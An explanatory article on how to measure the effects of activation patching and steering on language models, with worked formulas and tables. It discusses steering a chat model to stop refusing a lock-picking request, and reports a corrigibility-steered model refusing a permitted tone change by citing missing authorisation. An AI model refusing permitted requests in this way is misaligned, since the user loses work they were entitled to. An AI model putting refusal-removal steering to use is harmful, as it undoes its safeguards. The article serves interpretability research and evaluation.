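# Choosing outcome metrics for activation steering and patching when the target behaviour is fuzzy

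## What activation steering and patching do, and what an outcome metric is

Activation patching and activation steering both change a neural network's activations while it runs. Activations are the vectors, or lists of numbers, that the network computes at each layer and position as it processes an input. Researchers usually use patching to explain a model's behaviour. They replace an activation in one run with the activation from another run to see how it affects the output. Researchers use steering to change the model's behaviour, for example to make it more cheerful or less prone to refuse requests. They usually do this by adding a fixed vector to the activations.

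Either way, someone has to compare the model's output with and without the change and express the difference as a number. This is easy when the model names either Paris or Rome, but much harder when the claim is that the model became more honest, because there are several sensible ways to measure honesty and they do not always agree. Two researchers using different measures can look at the same outputs, and one may report success while the other reports failure.

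### From text to logits

A language model splits text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool that lets non-experts try patching. The model then maps each token to a vector, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately.

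Each layer in a transformer reads from a running total at each position and adds its own output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this total as the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and the output of every layer so far, and the vector can be hundreds of numbers long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. This additive design is a large part of why steering is simple to carry out. If a researcher adds a vector at layer 13, the later layers read it along with the rest of the stream.

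After the last layer, a final matrix (the unembedding) converts the residual stream into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token *i*. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens, with logits of 4 for "Rome", 2 for "Paris" and 0 for "Milan". Softmax gives them probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Now raise the logit of "Paris" by 2, and its probability climbs to 49.5%, level with "Rome". Give the same 2 points to "Milan" instead, and "Milan" only gets from 1.6% to 10.7%. So an identical push on the logits can look large or small once it becomes a probability. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability at all.

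Each run of the model produces one new token. The model then appends that token to the text and runs again, so a 200-token reply takes 200 runs, and a steering vector can act in each one.

### Activation patching

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a procedure that goes roughly like this:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one fact and lead to different answers, such as "The Colosseum is in" (the model continues with "Rome") and "The Louvre is in" ("Paris").
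2. Run the model on the first prompt and save its activations. This is the clean run.
3. Run the model on the second prompt and note the output. This is the corrupted run, where "corrupted" only means that the prompt no longer leads to the answer under study.
4. Run the second prompt again, but at one layer and position overwrite the activation with the one from the clean run.
5. Compare the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" with those from the two unpatched runs.
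6. Repeat for every layer and position of interest.

If the patched model answers "Rome", the copied activation was enough to convey the difference between the Colosseum and the Louvre. Copying a single activation sometimes flips the answer. Lincroft and colleagues copy the layer-20 activation at the word "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and the model's answer for the Colosseum changes from "Rome" to "Paris". More typically, the patched output falls between the outputs of the two unpatched runs, and the researcher needs a scale to measure how far it moved.

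The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can find. If the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" replaces the Louvre prompt, the same procedure locates where the model represents the language. If the prompts instead contrast "in the city of" with "in the country of", it locates the part that determines which fact about the Colosseum the model recalls. The procedure cannot detect anything the two prompts have in common, however much the model relies on it.

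The direction of patching also matters. The steps above copy clean activations into a corrupted run, which tests whether an activation is *sufficient* to restore the answer. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean activation was *necessary*. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric, and illustrate this with an imaginary circuit. Suppose component C gives the right answer only if components A and B both carry the right information. Restoring A alone then doesn't restore the answer, because B is still wrong, while corrupting A alone breaks it. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A restores the answer, and corrupting A doesn't change it because B still carries the right information. A researcher who ran only one of the two tests could easily conclude that A does not matter.

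### Activation steering

Steering also starts from a contrast, but the researcher reduces it to a single vector and then uses it on unrelated prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built a vector from only two words. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at one layer, multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added the result to the activations for a new prompt. The unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, while the steered model continued it with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

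A single pair of prompts makes for a noisy vector, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in other ways than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each of their pairs consists of the same two-option question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour (agreeing to be shut down, for instance) and once by the letter of the answer that shows its opposite. They recorded the activation at the answer letter and took the mean difference:

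$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\left[a_L(p, c_+) - a_L(p, c_-)\right]$$

Here *D* is the set of pairs, $a_L$ the activation at layer *L*, *p* the question, and $c_+$ and $c_-$ the two letters. When the model later writes a reply, each activation *a* at that layer, at every position after the user's prompt, becomes

$$a' = a + \lambda v$$

$\lambda$ is the steering strength. A negative strength pushes the model towards the opposite behaviour. The experimenter also chooses which layer to steer. When Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, layer 13 and its neighbours gave the largest effects.

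Steering strengths from different studies are not on the same scale. Turner and colleagues typically stayed below 15, and Panickssery and colleagues ran their main tests at 1 and −1. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, went no higher than 0.35 but added a vector at every layer. The effect of a given strength depends on how long the vector is, how many layers receive it and how large the activations already are. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, partly corrected for this by scaling their vectors to the average size of the residual stream at the chosen layer. On any scale, though, very high strengths seem to make the output worse. Panickssery and colleagues limited their range because larger multipliers reduced the quality of the text, and Lu and colleagues saw a similar drop at high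 strengths in models of 27 to 70 billion parameters.

Patching also gives researchers two fixed points to measure against, the clean output and the corrupted output, and the patched result usually falls between them. Steering has no built-in end points, and its formula doesn't specify how honest a fully steered model should be. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) therefore chooses its own end points, which are the unsteered model under a well-behaved system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and the same model under a malicious one. Steering then has to recover the gap between the two.

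### What an outcome metric is

An outcome metric is a rule that turns the outputs before and after an intervention into a number. In most studies the rule has two parts, a score *s* for a single output and an average over *n* prompts of how much that score changed:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[s(y_i^{\text{after}}) - s(y_i^{\text{before}})\right]$$

The averaging is routine. Most of the trouble sits in *s*, and researchers draw it from a handful of families.

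Logit scores use the model's raw outputs directly, most often as the logit of one answer minus the logit of a rival. Image distances measure how far apart two images are, either in pixel values or in how different they would look to a viewer. They are used for interventions inside image generators, such as the one in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) that moved all the apples in a picture into one corner. Judges' labels come from a trained classifier or a language model that reads each output. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4 rate from 1 to 10 how strongly an answer showed the behaviour. Human ratings come from people, as when Diallo and colleagues collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 participants on the emotion and comprehensibility of steered text. Task accuracy is the share of correct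 answers on a test with an answer key, and steering studies mostly use it to check whether the intervention did damage elsewhere.

Researchers can also score outputs by matching words against a list, which takes fewer resources than using the judge. Turner and colleagues did this to test a steering vector for the topic of weddings. The share of completions with a wedding-related word rose from about 2% to more than 90% at the best layer. Word matching is probably fine for a topic, since a text that repeatedly mentions brides and honeymoons is very likely about weddings, but it is riskier when the words are a proxy for something else.

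### What makes a behaviour fuzzy

Answering "Paris" is about as clearly defined as a behaviour can be, because there is one right token and anyone can check whether the model produced it. Logits, probabilities and accuracy may give different estimates of how much a particular activation contributed, but they all relate to the model producing that token.

No single token shows whether a model is honest. One researcher might count false statements, while another might check whether the model withholds things it would otherwise have said. Suppose a model is steered so heavily that it answers every question with "I don't know", though it could answer half of them correctly before. It would be perfectly honest by the first measure, because it says nothing false about the world, but worse than before by the second.

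A fuzzy behaviour has several reasonable indicators that can give conflicting results, and no agreed ground truth. An indicator is anything countable used to represent the behaviour, such as a refusal phrase or a rating. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, the indicator for honesty is a score from 0 to 100 that a language model judge gives each reply. The same judge scores coherence separately. This choice is defensible, but the honesty score measures how honest the replies look to one judge under one set of instructions, and whether that judge is reliable is a separate question.

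Refusal sounds a good deal sharper than honesty. Surely a model either turns a request down or it doesn't? Suppose a researcher steers a chat model to stop it from refusing, and tests it with a request to explain how to pick a simple door lock. Before steering, the model replies: "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." After strong steering it replies: "The lock is lock of the pin, and pin the door is good for pin pin the lock." The new reply contains no refusal phrase, gives no help and reads badly. Here is how three plausible metrics would score the pair:

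| Score | Before | After | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrase present (0 or 1) | 1 | 0 | Steering removed the refusal |
| Usable help with the request (0 to 2) | 0 | 0 | Steering had no effect |
| Fluency (0 to 2) | 2 | 0 | Steering damaged the model |

Each of the three scores is accurate for what it counts, but it would be a mistake to rename the first row "refusal rate" and report that it fell from 100% to zero.

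The second row can mislead in the other direction if the researcher wants the model to stay safe. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), one of the judges records whether a reply refuses and rates how convincing and how specific it is. A resulting score of zero can mean an explicit refusal or a reply with the lowest marks for both qualities. With a score like that, the gibberish about the lock could be mistaken for caution.

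The problem remains when a judge gives a label instead of a number. The false-refusal test in *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) has GPT-4o label replies as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, and counts a partial refusal as half. The lock reply does not clearly fit any of these labels, so it could add 0, 0.5 or 1 to the refusal count, depending on which one the judge picks. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have a judge give each reply separate scores from 0 to 2 for the target concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. A garbled reply therefore loses fluency points whatever its score for the target concept.

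## Saying what would count as success

The gibberish about the door lock counts as a success if the researcher claimed that steering stops the usual refusal, but not if the claim was that steering makes the model more willing to help. So the researcher has to settle the claim before choosing a metric. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) sets out four requirements for steering evaluations, and also recommends that researchers state which properties of the steered text would count as success or failure.

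### Three kinds of claim

Studies of patching and steering usually make one of three kinds of claim. A localisation claim is that some part of the model carries certain information. A control claim is that an intervention changes the model's behaviour in use. A comparison claim is that one method works better than another.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs | A result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
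| Localisation | The layer-14 activation at the last word carries the information that a request is harmful | Patching that activation changes whether the model refuses, and patching comparable activations does not | Patching it, in either direction, has no more effect than patching the comparable ones |
| Control | Adding this vector makes the model's emails more formal | Emails written for new prompts are more formal than the unsteered model's | Only the test answers change, and the emails stay as they were |
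| Comparison | Method A makes emails more formal than method B does | A has the larger effect when both methods cost the same in text quality | B does as well as A at that cost |

Localisation claims are easy to overstate. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to show which claims different kinds of evidence support. Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations, and it predicts from one layer whether the model will refuse. The probe's accuracy shows that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both. If the researcher changes the activations and the refusal rate moves, then intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. That still doesn't show that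 the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) also points out that a probe may do well early in the network simply because the relevant words are in the prompt.

A component may work only together with another one, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's imaginary circuit. Patching it alone could then leave the output unchanged, so Lincroft and colleagues are a bit too quick to read a null result as a sign that the relevant information is elsewhere.

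*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) has a good example of strong evidence, from a model that tracks a changing state. In one version of the task, removing a single attention connection at layer 22 eliminated 94% of the effect under study. Removing matched control connections left the effect intact, restoring the original connection brought the effect back, and the result held on a separate split of the data. In another version, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect, so the paper claims only a partial localisation, spread over several connections. Even a design like this needs a suitable readout when the behaviour is fuzzy. *Weight Patching* (2026) argues that single-token scores are often too narrow for behaviours such as instruction following.

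Finding information in an activation doesn't mean that a researcher can use it for control. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect ten topics, such as coffee and yoga. Every probe reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data. But steering with the probes' directions took much larger edits than the best methods needed to get a reasonable success rate, probably because the probes had learned incidental features of the training sentences. Patching a single layer can also recover little of a behaviour that the model performs well. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), an instruction-tuned Gemma model was more accurate than the Llama models on tasks such as forming the past tense, but single-layer patching recovered only about 10% of the behaviour on average in Gemma, against 28–30% in the Llama models, possibly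 because the effect in Gemma is spread over many layers.

A control claim can also fail because the score moved for the wrong reason. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, found cases where a steering gain followed the letter of an answer rather than its meaning. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a vector meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct less sycophantic passed the usual test, which checks only whether the model agrees less with statements it should reject. But the vector also reduced agreement with true statements. It reduced sycophantic agreement much more, so it wasn't useless, but the model had become less agreeable in general, and calling it "less sycophantic" was too generous.

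The main difficulty in comparing steering methods is choosing a fair point of comparison. Their steering strengths are on different scales, so using equal values doesn't make the comparison fair. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) searches for the strength at which each method's text scores 80 for coherence, then compares how strongly the target trait shows at those strengths. The choice of score can also change which method ranks first. *Exposure is not manifestation* (2026) makes this point about evaluators rather than steering methods, noting that separating two distinct targets merged into one score can change which evaluator ranks first.

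### Construct validity

All of this assumes that the score measures the behaviour in the claim. Social scientists call this construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what it is supposed to measure.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes reliability as agreement under the same conditions, and validity as agreement with what the measure is meant to capture. A program that searches for "I'm sorry, but I can't" is perfectly reliable because it gives the same answer every time, but it may still be a poor measure of refusal.

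BBQ is a widely used test of social bias. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that ranking the models by BBQ accuracy gave an order closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. So if steering raises a model's BBQ accuracy, it may have improved the model's reasoning, or just made it more willing to say "not answerable", rather than reduced its bias.

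Such problems seem to be common. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence of construct validity. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models quite differently, and some pairs of refusal benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. A shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

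This means that a researcher can't pick any test labelled "refusal" and expect similar results from the others. It doesn't prove that the safety benchmarks are bad, because, as Desai and colleagues note, a concept like bias may have several parts that needn't change together.

Two metrics that agree on ordinary text may diverge on text from a steered model, so it's worth validating a metric on both. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) scored the readability of summaries with more than one metric. When they combined prompting with steering strengths above 2 in a small Llama model, the text degraded badly and the metrics gave conflicting scores for its complexity.

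### When counting words is enough

A very simple indicator worked in the wedding experiment by Turner and colleagues. They counted a completion as a success if it contained any of nine words, among them "marry", "bride" and "honeymoon". The list misses few completions about weddings, since such text will usually include one of these words before long.

Another test used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text (lower is better). Steering lowered GPT-2-XL's perplexity on wedding-related sentences from the web and left it about the same on unrelated ones. The tokens that gained the most probability were also mostly wedding-related. The perplexity test isn't fully independent, since the same nine words determined which web documents counted as wedding-related, but the token check didn't need a list drawn up in advance.

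Bhalla and colleagues turned this kind of counting into a general criterion, the intervention success rate. They used ten topics, each a word or phrase, and counted an intervention as successful if its topic appeared in the output. They wrote 210 open-ended prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?", because a question with one correct answer leaves no room to mention a topic such as yoga. They deliberately chose easy topics and regard the results as a kind of upper bound on how well the methods work. The rate also depends on the length of the output. Asking the model to discuss the topic would succeed almost every time in a long text, but less often within the 30 tokens they allowed.

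A success rate alone can count incoherent text as a success. One steered model named its favourite song as "Yoga, Yoga, Yoga" by "Yoga Yoga Yoga", and continued in the same way. Bhalla and colleagues therefore added a second criterion, coherence, for which a language model rates whether the output is grammatical, consistent and relevant to the prompt. The yoga song scored 3, while a sentence about yoga retreats in Costa Rica scored 7. They then plotted coherence against success to show the trade-off. The two best methods reached success rates of roughly 0.5 and 0.6 with coherence close to the unmodified model's, but plain prompting did better.

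Counting becomes unreliable as the target becomes more abstract. Bhalla and colleagues used a keyword detector for religious speech, and one steered model produced "the piano is actually a Christian Muslim", which contains two religious keywords but makes no sense.

Corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it, is harder still, because no particular words mark it. Pres and colleagues steered a model to be more corrigible and asked it to authorise a switch to a more formal tone. The model replied that it strove to improve its communication style but couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation. Scoring this reply with a word list that included "improve" and "authorisation" would make it a success, even though the model had refused the request. They also warn that a badly chosen list makes comparisons between behaviours unfair, since a method can look worse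 on one behaviour only because the word list for that behaviour is worse.

### Splitting a behaviour into indicators

If no single count is enough, researchers can use several indicators and decide in advance how to read them. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, describe a procedure for this from the social sciences. The researcher first narrows a broad concept to an explicit definition, which includes the indicators and how they combine, and only then builds instruments such as classifiers or instructions for human raters. Wallach and colleagues think that machine-learning researchers often skip the definition, which makes it hard to know what they have measured.

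Take the claim that a vector makes a model's emails more formal. Three indicators of formality might be:

- the number of contractions and slang words, which should fall
- the Heylighen–Dewaele score, a formula that uses the mix of parts of speech and rises with nouns and falls with pronouns and verbs
- a judge's rating of formality

Two more measurements should stay where they were: reading difficulty, and the share of emails that do what the user asked. The researcher can then write down what each pattern would mean before running anything:

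| Pattern | Conclusion, written beforehand |
|---|---|
| Contractions fall, but the formula and the judge's rating stay flat | The vector suppresses a few words. Drop the claim about formality. |
| The formula rises, but the judge's rating does not | The emails may have turned into lists or fragments full of nouns. Read a sample before claiming anything. |
| Only the judge's rating rises | Either the judge has noticed something the counts miss, or it is rewarding politeness. Ask people to rate a sample. |
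| All three indicate more formality, and reading difficulty rises too | The vector changes two things. Report both, and don't claim control of formality alone. |
| All three indicate more formality, but fewer emails do what the user asked | The vector works on style but fails in use. |

The timing matters because almost any of these rows could be called a success once the results are in. If only the judge's rating goes up, a researcher can then decide that the judge was the best indicator. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly says that claims about a model's internals need predictable intervention effects and clear criteria for success or failure.

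Agreement between indicators is stronger evidence for the claim when the indicators are more different from each other, because two judges with nearly the same instructions could easily make the same mistake.

### Measuring unintended changes in a goal space

The fourth row of the table, where reading difficulty rises along with formality, is a real problem. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) asked language models to rewrite texts and measured each text's reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They rescaled these four dimensions to run from 0 to 1 and treated the original text, the user's goal and the model's output as points in one "goal space". The steering error is the distance between the output and the goal.

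This error has two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the direction the user asked for, divided by the size of the requested change. Orthogonality is the error at right angles to that direction, divided by how far the text actually moved. Zero is ideal for both.

Suppose a text starts at 0.3 for difficulty and 0.4 for formality, and the user wants difficulty to rise to 0.7 with formality unchanged. The output lands at 0.6 for difficulty and 0.7 for formality. A score for difficulty alone looks respectable, since the model made three quarters of the requested change. In goal space, with *e* for the steering error:

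$$e = \sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.32$$

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.25, \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2}} \approx 0.71$$

Most of the error comes from a change that nobody requested, and the single score would have missed it entirely.

The invented orthogonality of 0.71 is close to the median of 0.718 that Chang and colleagues found for Llama-3.3-70B over 2,048 rewriting goals. When they asked the model to make a text harder to read and said nothing about formality, it tended to make the text more formal too. Its median error was also higher when the user wanted difficulty and formality to move in opposite directions (0.535) than when the user wanted them to move together (0.404).

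Chang and colleagues tested prompting, repeated sampling and further training, not activation steering, but the measure uses only the texts, so it should work for steering too. Steering vectors can have this kind of side effect. Braun and colleagues found that steering a Qwen model towards toxicity also made its summaries more negative, while steering it towards negative sentiment barely changed toxicity. They could see this asymmetry only because they scored both properties every time.

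A low side-effect score isn't enough either. Before further training, a smaller Llama model copied the source text in 13% of Chang and colleagues' test cases, which avoids side effects by changing nothing. When they trained the model to minimise only orthogonality, their side-effect measure, the score fell almost to zero but miscalibration got worse.

The space also covers only the dimensions the researcher includes, and garbled text still gets coordinates in it. Chang and colleagues filtered out refusals and degenerate outputs before scoring, which removed at most six responses from any test set. Strong steering could produce far more such outputs, and discarding them would hide the damage. They should count as failures, or at least appear in the results.

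## Scoring patches with logits, probabilities and accuracy

Most patching studies avoid the problem of garbled text by measuring only the scores the model assigns to possible next tokens at a single step, so there is no reply to judge. Researchers can turn those scores into a number in several reasonable ways, and the choice can change which parts of the model appear to matter.

### Six scores for one patch

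Call the right answer *r* and its rival *r′*. The logit difference is

$$\mathrm{LD} = z_r - z_{r'}$$

A change of 2 may be large for one pair of prompts and small for another, so researchers usually put the patched run on a scale from the corrupted run (0) to the clean run (1):

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

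This normalised recovery can fall outside that range. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports negative values instead of rounding them up to zero, because a negative value means the model performed worse after the intervention than in the corrupted run. The ratio also becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) dropped such pairs, which left 229 of 256 in one test.

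The second score is the probability $p_r$ from the softmax formula, or its logarithm. The third is the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p_r}{1-p_r} = z_r - \log\sum_{j \neq r} e^{z_j}$$

The right-hand side shows that log-odds compares the answer with all other tokens combined, whereas the logit difference compares it with one chosen rival.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens with the clean run's:

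$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_i P_{\text{clean}}(i)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(i)}{P(i)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) defines a patch's effect on this score as how much the patch lowers it. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model ranks the right answer first.

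Now suppose only two answers are possible, and that the logit difference is +3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. Patch A adds 2 to the logit difference. Patch B, somewhere else in the model, adds another 2. This is how much of the gap the patches recover on each score:

| Score | Either patch alone (LD = −1) | Both patches (LD = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 33% | 67% |
| Log-odds | 33% | 67% |
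| Probability | 24% | 76% |
| Log-probability | 58% | 91% |
| KL divergence | 60% | 94% |
| Accuracy | 0% | 100% |

(Log-odds matches the logit difference here only because there are no other tokens.)

A and B have equal effects, but their individual recoveries sum to the pair's recovery only on the first two scores. By probability, each patch alone recovers 24% and the pair recovers 76%, well above the sum of 48%. By log-probability, the pair recovers less than the sum. A researcher who patches one component at a time and scores by accuracy would discard both A and B, although patching them together completely fixes the answer.

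Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the logit difference works well for scoring patches because components contribute to it additively. Each component adds to the residual stream, and so also to the logit difference, apart from a rescaling step before the unembedding. A component's effect on probability, however, depends on what every other component has contributed.

### What each score misses

The logit difference ignores anything that raises the logits of both answers equally, which is usually why people use it. Zhang and Nanda give the example of an attention head that raises the logits of all names. The logit difference leaves out such a head, as it should if the question is how the model chooses Mary over John.

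The logit difference doesn't show whether the model would give either answer. It can be +5 when both tokens have a probability below 1%. This is one reason *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses both logits and probabilities when patching models that answer multiple-choice questions. Probabilities show how the answer compares with the rest of the vocabulary and are easier to compare between models, whose logits are often on different scales.

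A more worrying problem is that the logit difference can rise because the rival answer's logit falls. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the corrupted model is probably confident in the wrong answer, so a patch that simply damages the model will lower that answer's logit and look helpful. In the example above, a patch that damaged the model so that both answers were equally likely would have a logit difference of 0 and score 50%, which is higher than patch A. An easy remedy is to look at the two answers' logits or log-probabilities separately.

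Probability is insensitive near 0 and 1, and log-probability is insensitive near 1. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 2 chat models to complete a fact truthfully while forbidding the correct answer. The ban cut the odds of that answer more than a thousandfold on average, so they needed a score that stays sensitive near 0 and 1. For example, an intervention that moves a token from 99% to 99.9999% raises its probability by less than one percentage point and its log-probability by 0.01, but its logit by 9.22.

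If an intervention adds *c* to one logit and leaves the others alone, the log-odds of that token rise by exactly *c*, because the second term in the formula above doesn't change. Wang and colleagues used log-odds to rank 1,057 components of the smallest model by how strongly they suppressed the forbidden answer, and found that the top 35 together were enough to produce the full effect. The sum of the individual effects slightly underestimated the components' joint effect.

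KL divergence can be computed without a list of answers, but it also counts changes unrelated to the target behaviour. If a patch restores "Rome" and makes the model slightly more likely to put "the" before it, the second change worsens the patch's score. Accuracy changes only when the output crosses a threshold, so using it can mean missing a component that makes a large contribution and attributing the whole effect to the one that happens to push the output past the threshold.

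### Two scores for the same patches

Zhang and Nanda tested how much these differences matter in practice. They revisited a 2022 hypothesis by Meng and colleagues that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject (for example, the end of "Eiffel Tower").

They built 145 pairs of prompts about facts and corrupted the subject in two ways. Token replacement swaps the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum. Gaussian noising keeps the words but adds large random noise to their embeddings. They then restored clean MLP outputs, five neighbouring layers at a time, at every position in the prompt. For each score, they summed the effects over all layers, then divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

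| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A researcher who saw only the ratio of 4.33 would conclude that the last subject token is by far the most important. With the logit difference, the two totals are nearly equal, and when noise is also used, the middle tokens have the larger total. The model and the facts are the same in all four cells. The experiment can't show which ratio is right, because nobody knows the true one, but it shows that the conclusion that the last subject token matters most depends partly on the score.

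The corruption method also had a large effect. Patching at the last subject token gave a clear peak around layer 16 under noise, two to five times as high as under token replacement. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Their evidence, which they call tentative, comes from indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test in which GPT-2 small completes sentences about two people. If Mary and John go shopping and John then hands something to someone, the missing name should be "Mary". In clean runs, the heads that copy the right name gave it 58% of their attention on average. After noising, they gave 26% to the right name and 21% to the other, so the noise seems to have disrupted the copying mechanism as well as removing information.

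The same task shows how probability can miss a component. GPT-2 small has two "negative" heads that make the right name less likely. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. In the corrupted run, the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. The detection threshold was −0.027, so one of the negative heads, which scored −0.022, went undetected. When they replaced all the names in the prompt with unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.0005. They then detected neither head using probability, but still detected both using the logit difference.

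They recommend the logit difference, with token replacement where possible. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and patched in only one direction, from clean into corrupted.

Heimersheim and Nanda also distinguish exploratory from confirmatory patching. In exploratory patching, the researcher patches components one at a time to find out which are involved. Partial effects matter a lot here, so the score should be continuous and roughly linear in the logits. In confirmatory patching, the researcher patches many components at once to check a hypothesis about them. The answer should then be close to yes or no, and different scores should mostly give similar results. Accuracy is a good choice in this case, and it often measures what people care about anyway. Since running the model takes far more compute than calculating a score, they suggest calculating several every time. Where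 the scores differ, they trust the logit difference most.

### High scores by the wrong route

Even a well-chosen score measures only the output, and a patch can produce the right output through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed this for patches that replace only an activation's component along a single direction. Researchers often find such a direction by training, using an optimiser to search for the one whose patching has the biggest effect on the answer.

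They used the IOI task and tried to make the model give the wrong name by patching in information about which name came first. Their main score was the fractional logit difference decrease:

$$\mathrm{FLDD} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{unpatched}}}$$

An average above 100% means the patched model ranks the wrong name above the correct one more often than not. They also recorded interchange accuracy, the share of patches after which the model predicted the wrong name. The "disconnected part" in the table is the part of a direction that the relevant later components cannot read.

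| What they patched | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in an MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

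The first three rows are odd. Patching one direction in the MLP layer removes almost half of the logit difference, but patching the entire layer, which includes that direction, doesn't reduce it at all. Most of the direction's effect also disappears without its disconnected part, even though that part by definition has no influence on the output.

Makelov and colleagues explain this with a tiny network. It turns an input *x* into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output is always *x*. The first hidden value is disconnected, meaning it doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is always 0. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5. Patching either of these two values alone doesn't change the output. But patching along the diagonal between them turns (1, 0, 1)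 into (3, 2, 1), because the variation in the disconnected value switches on the dormant one. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so the patch looks like a complete success, although the network normally carries the input in the third value, which the patch didn't touch.

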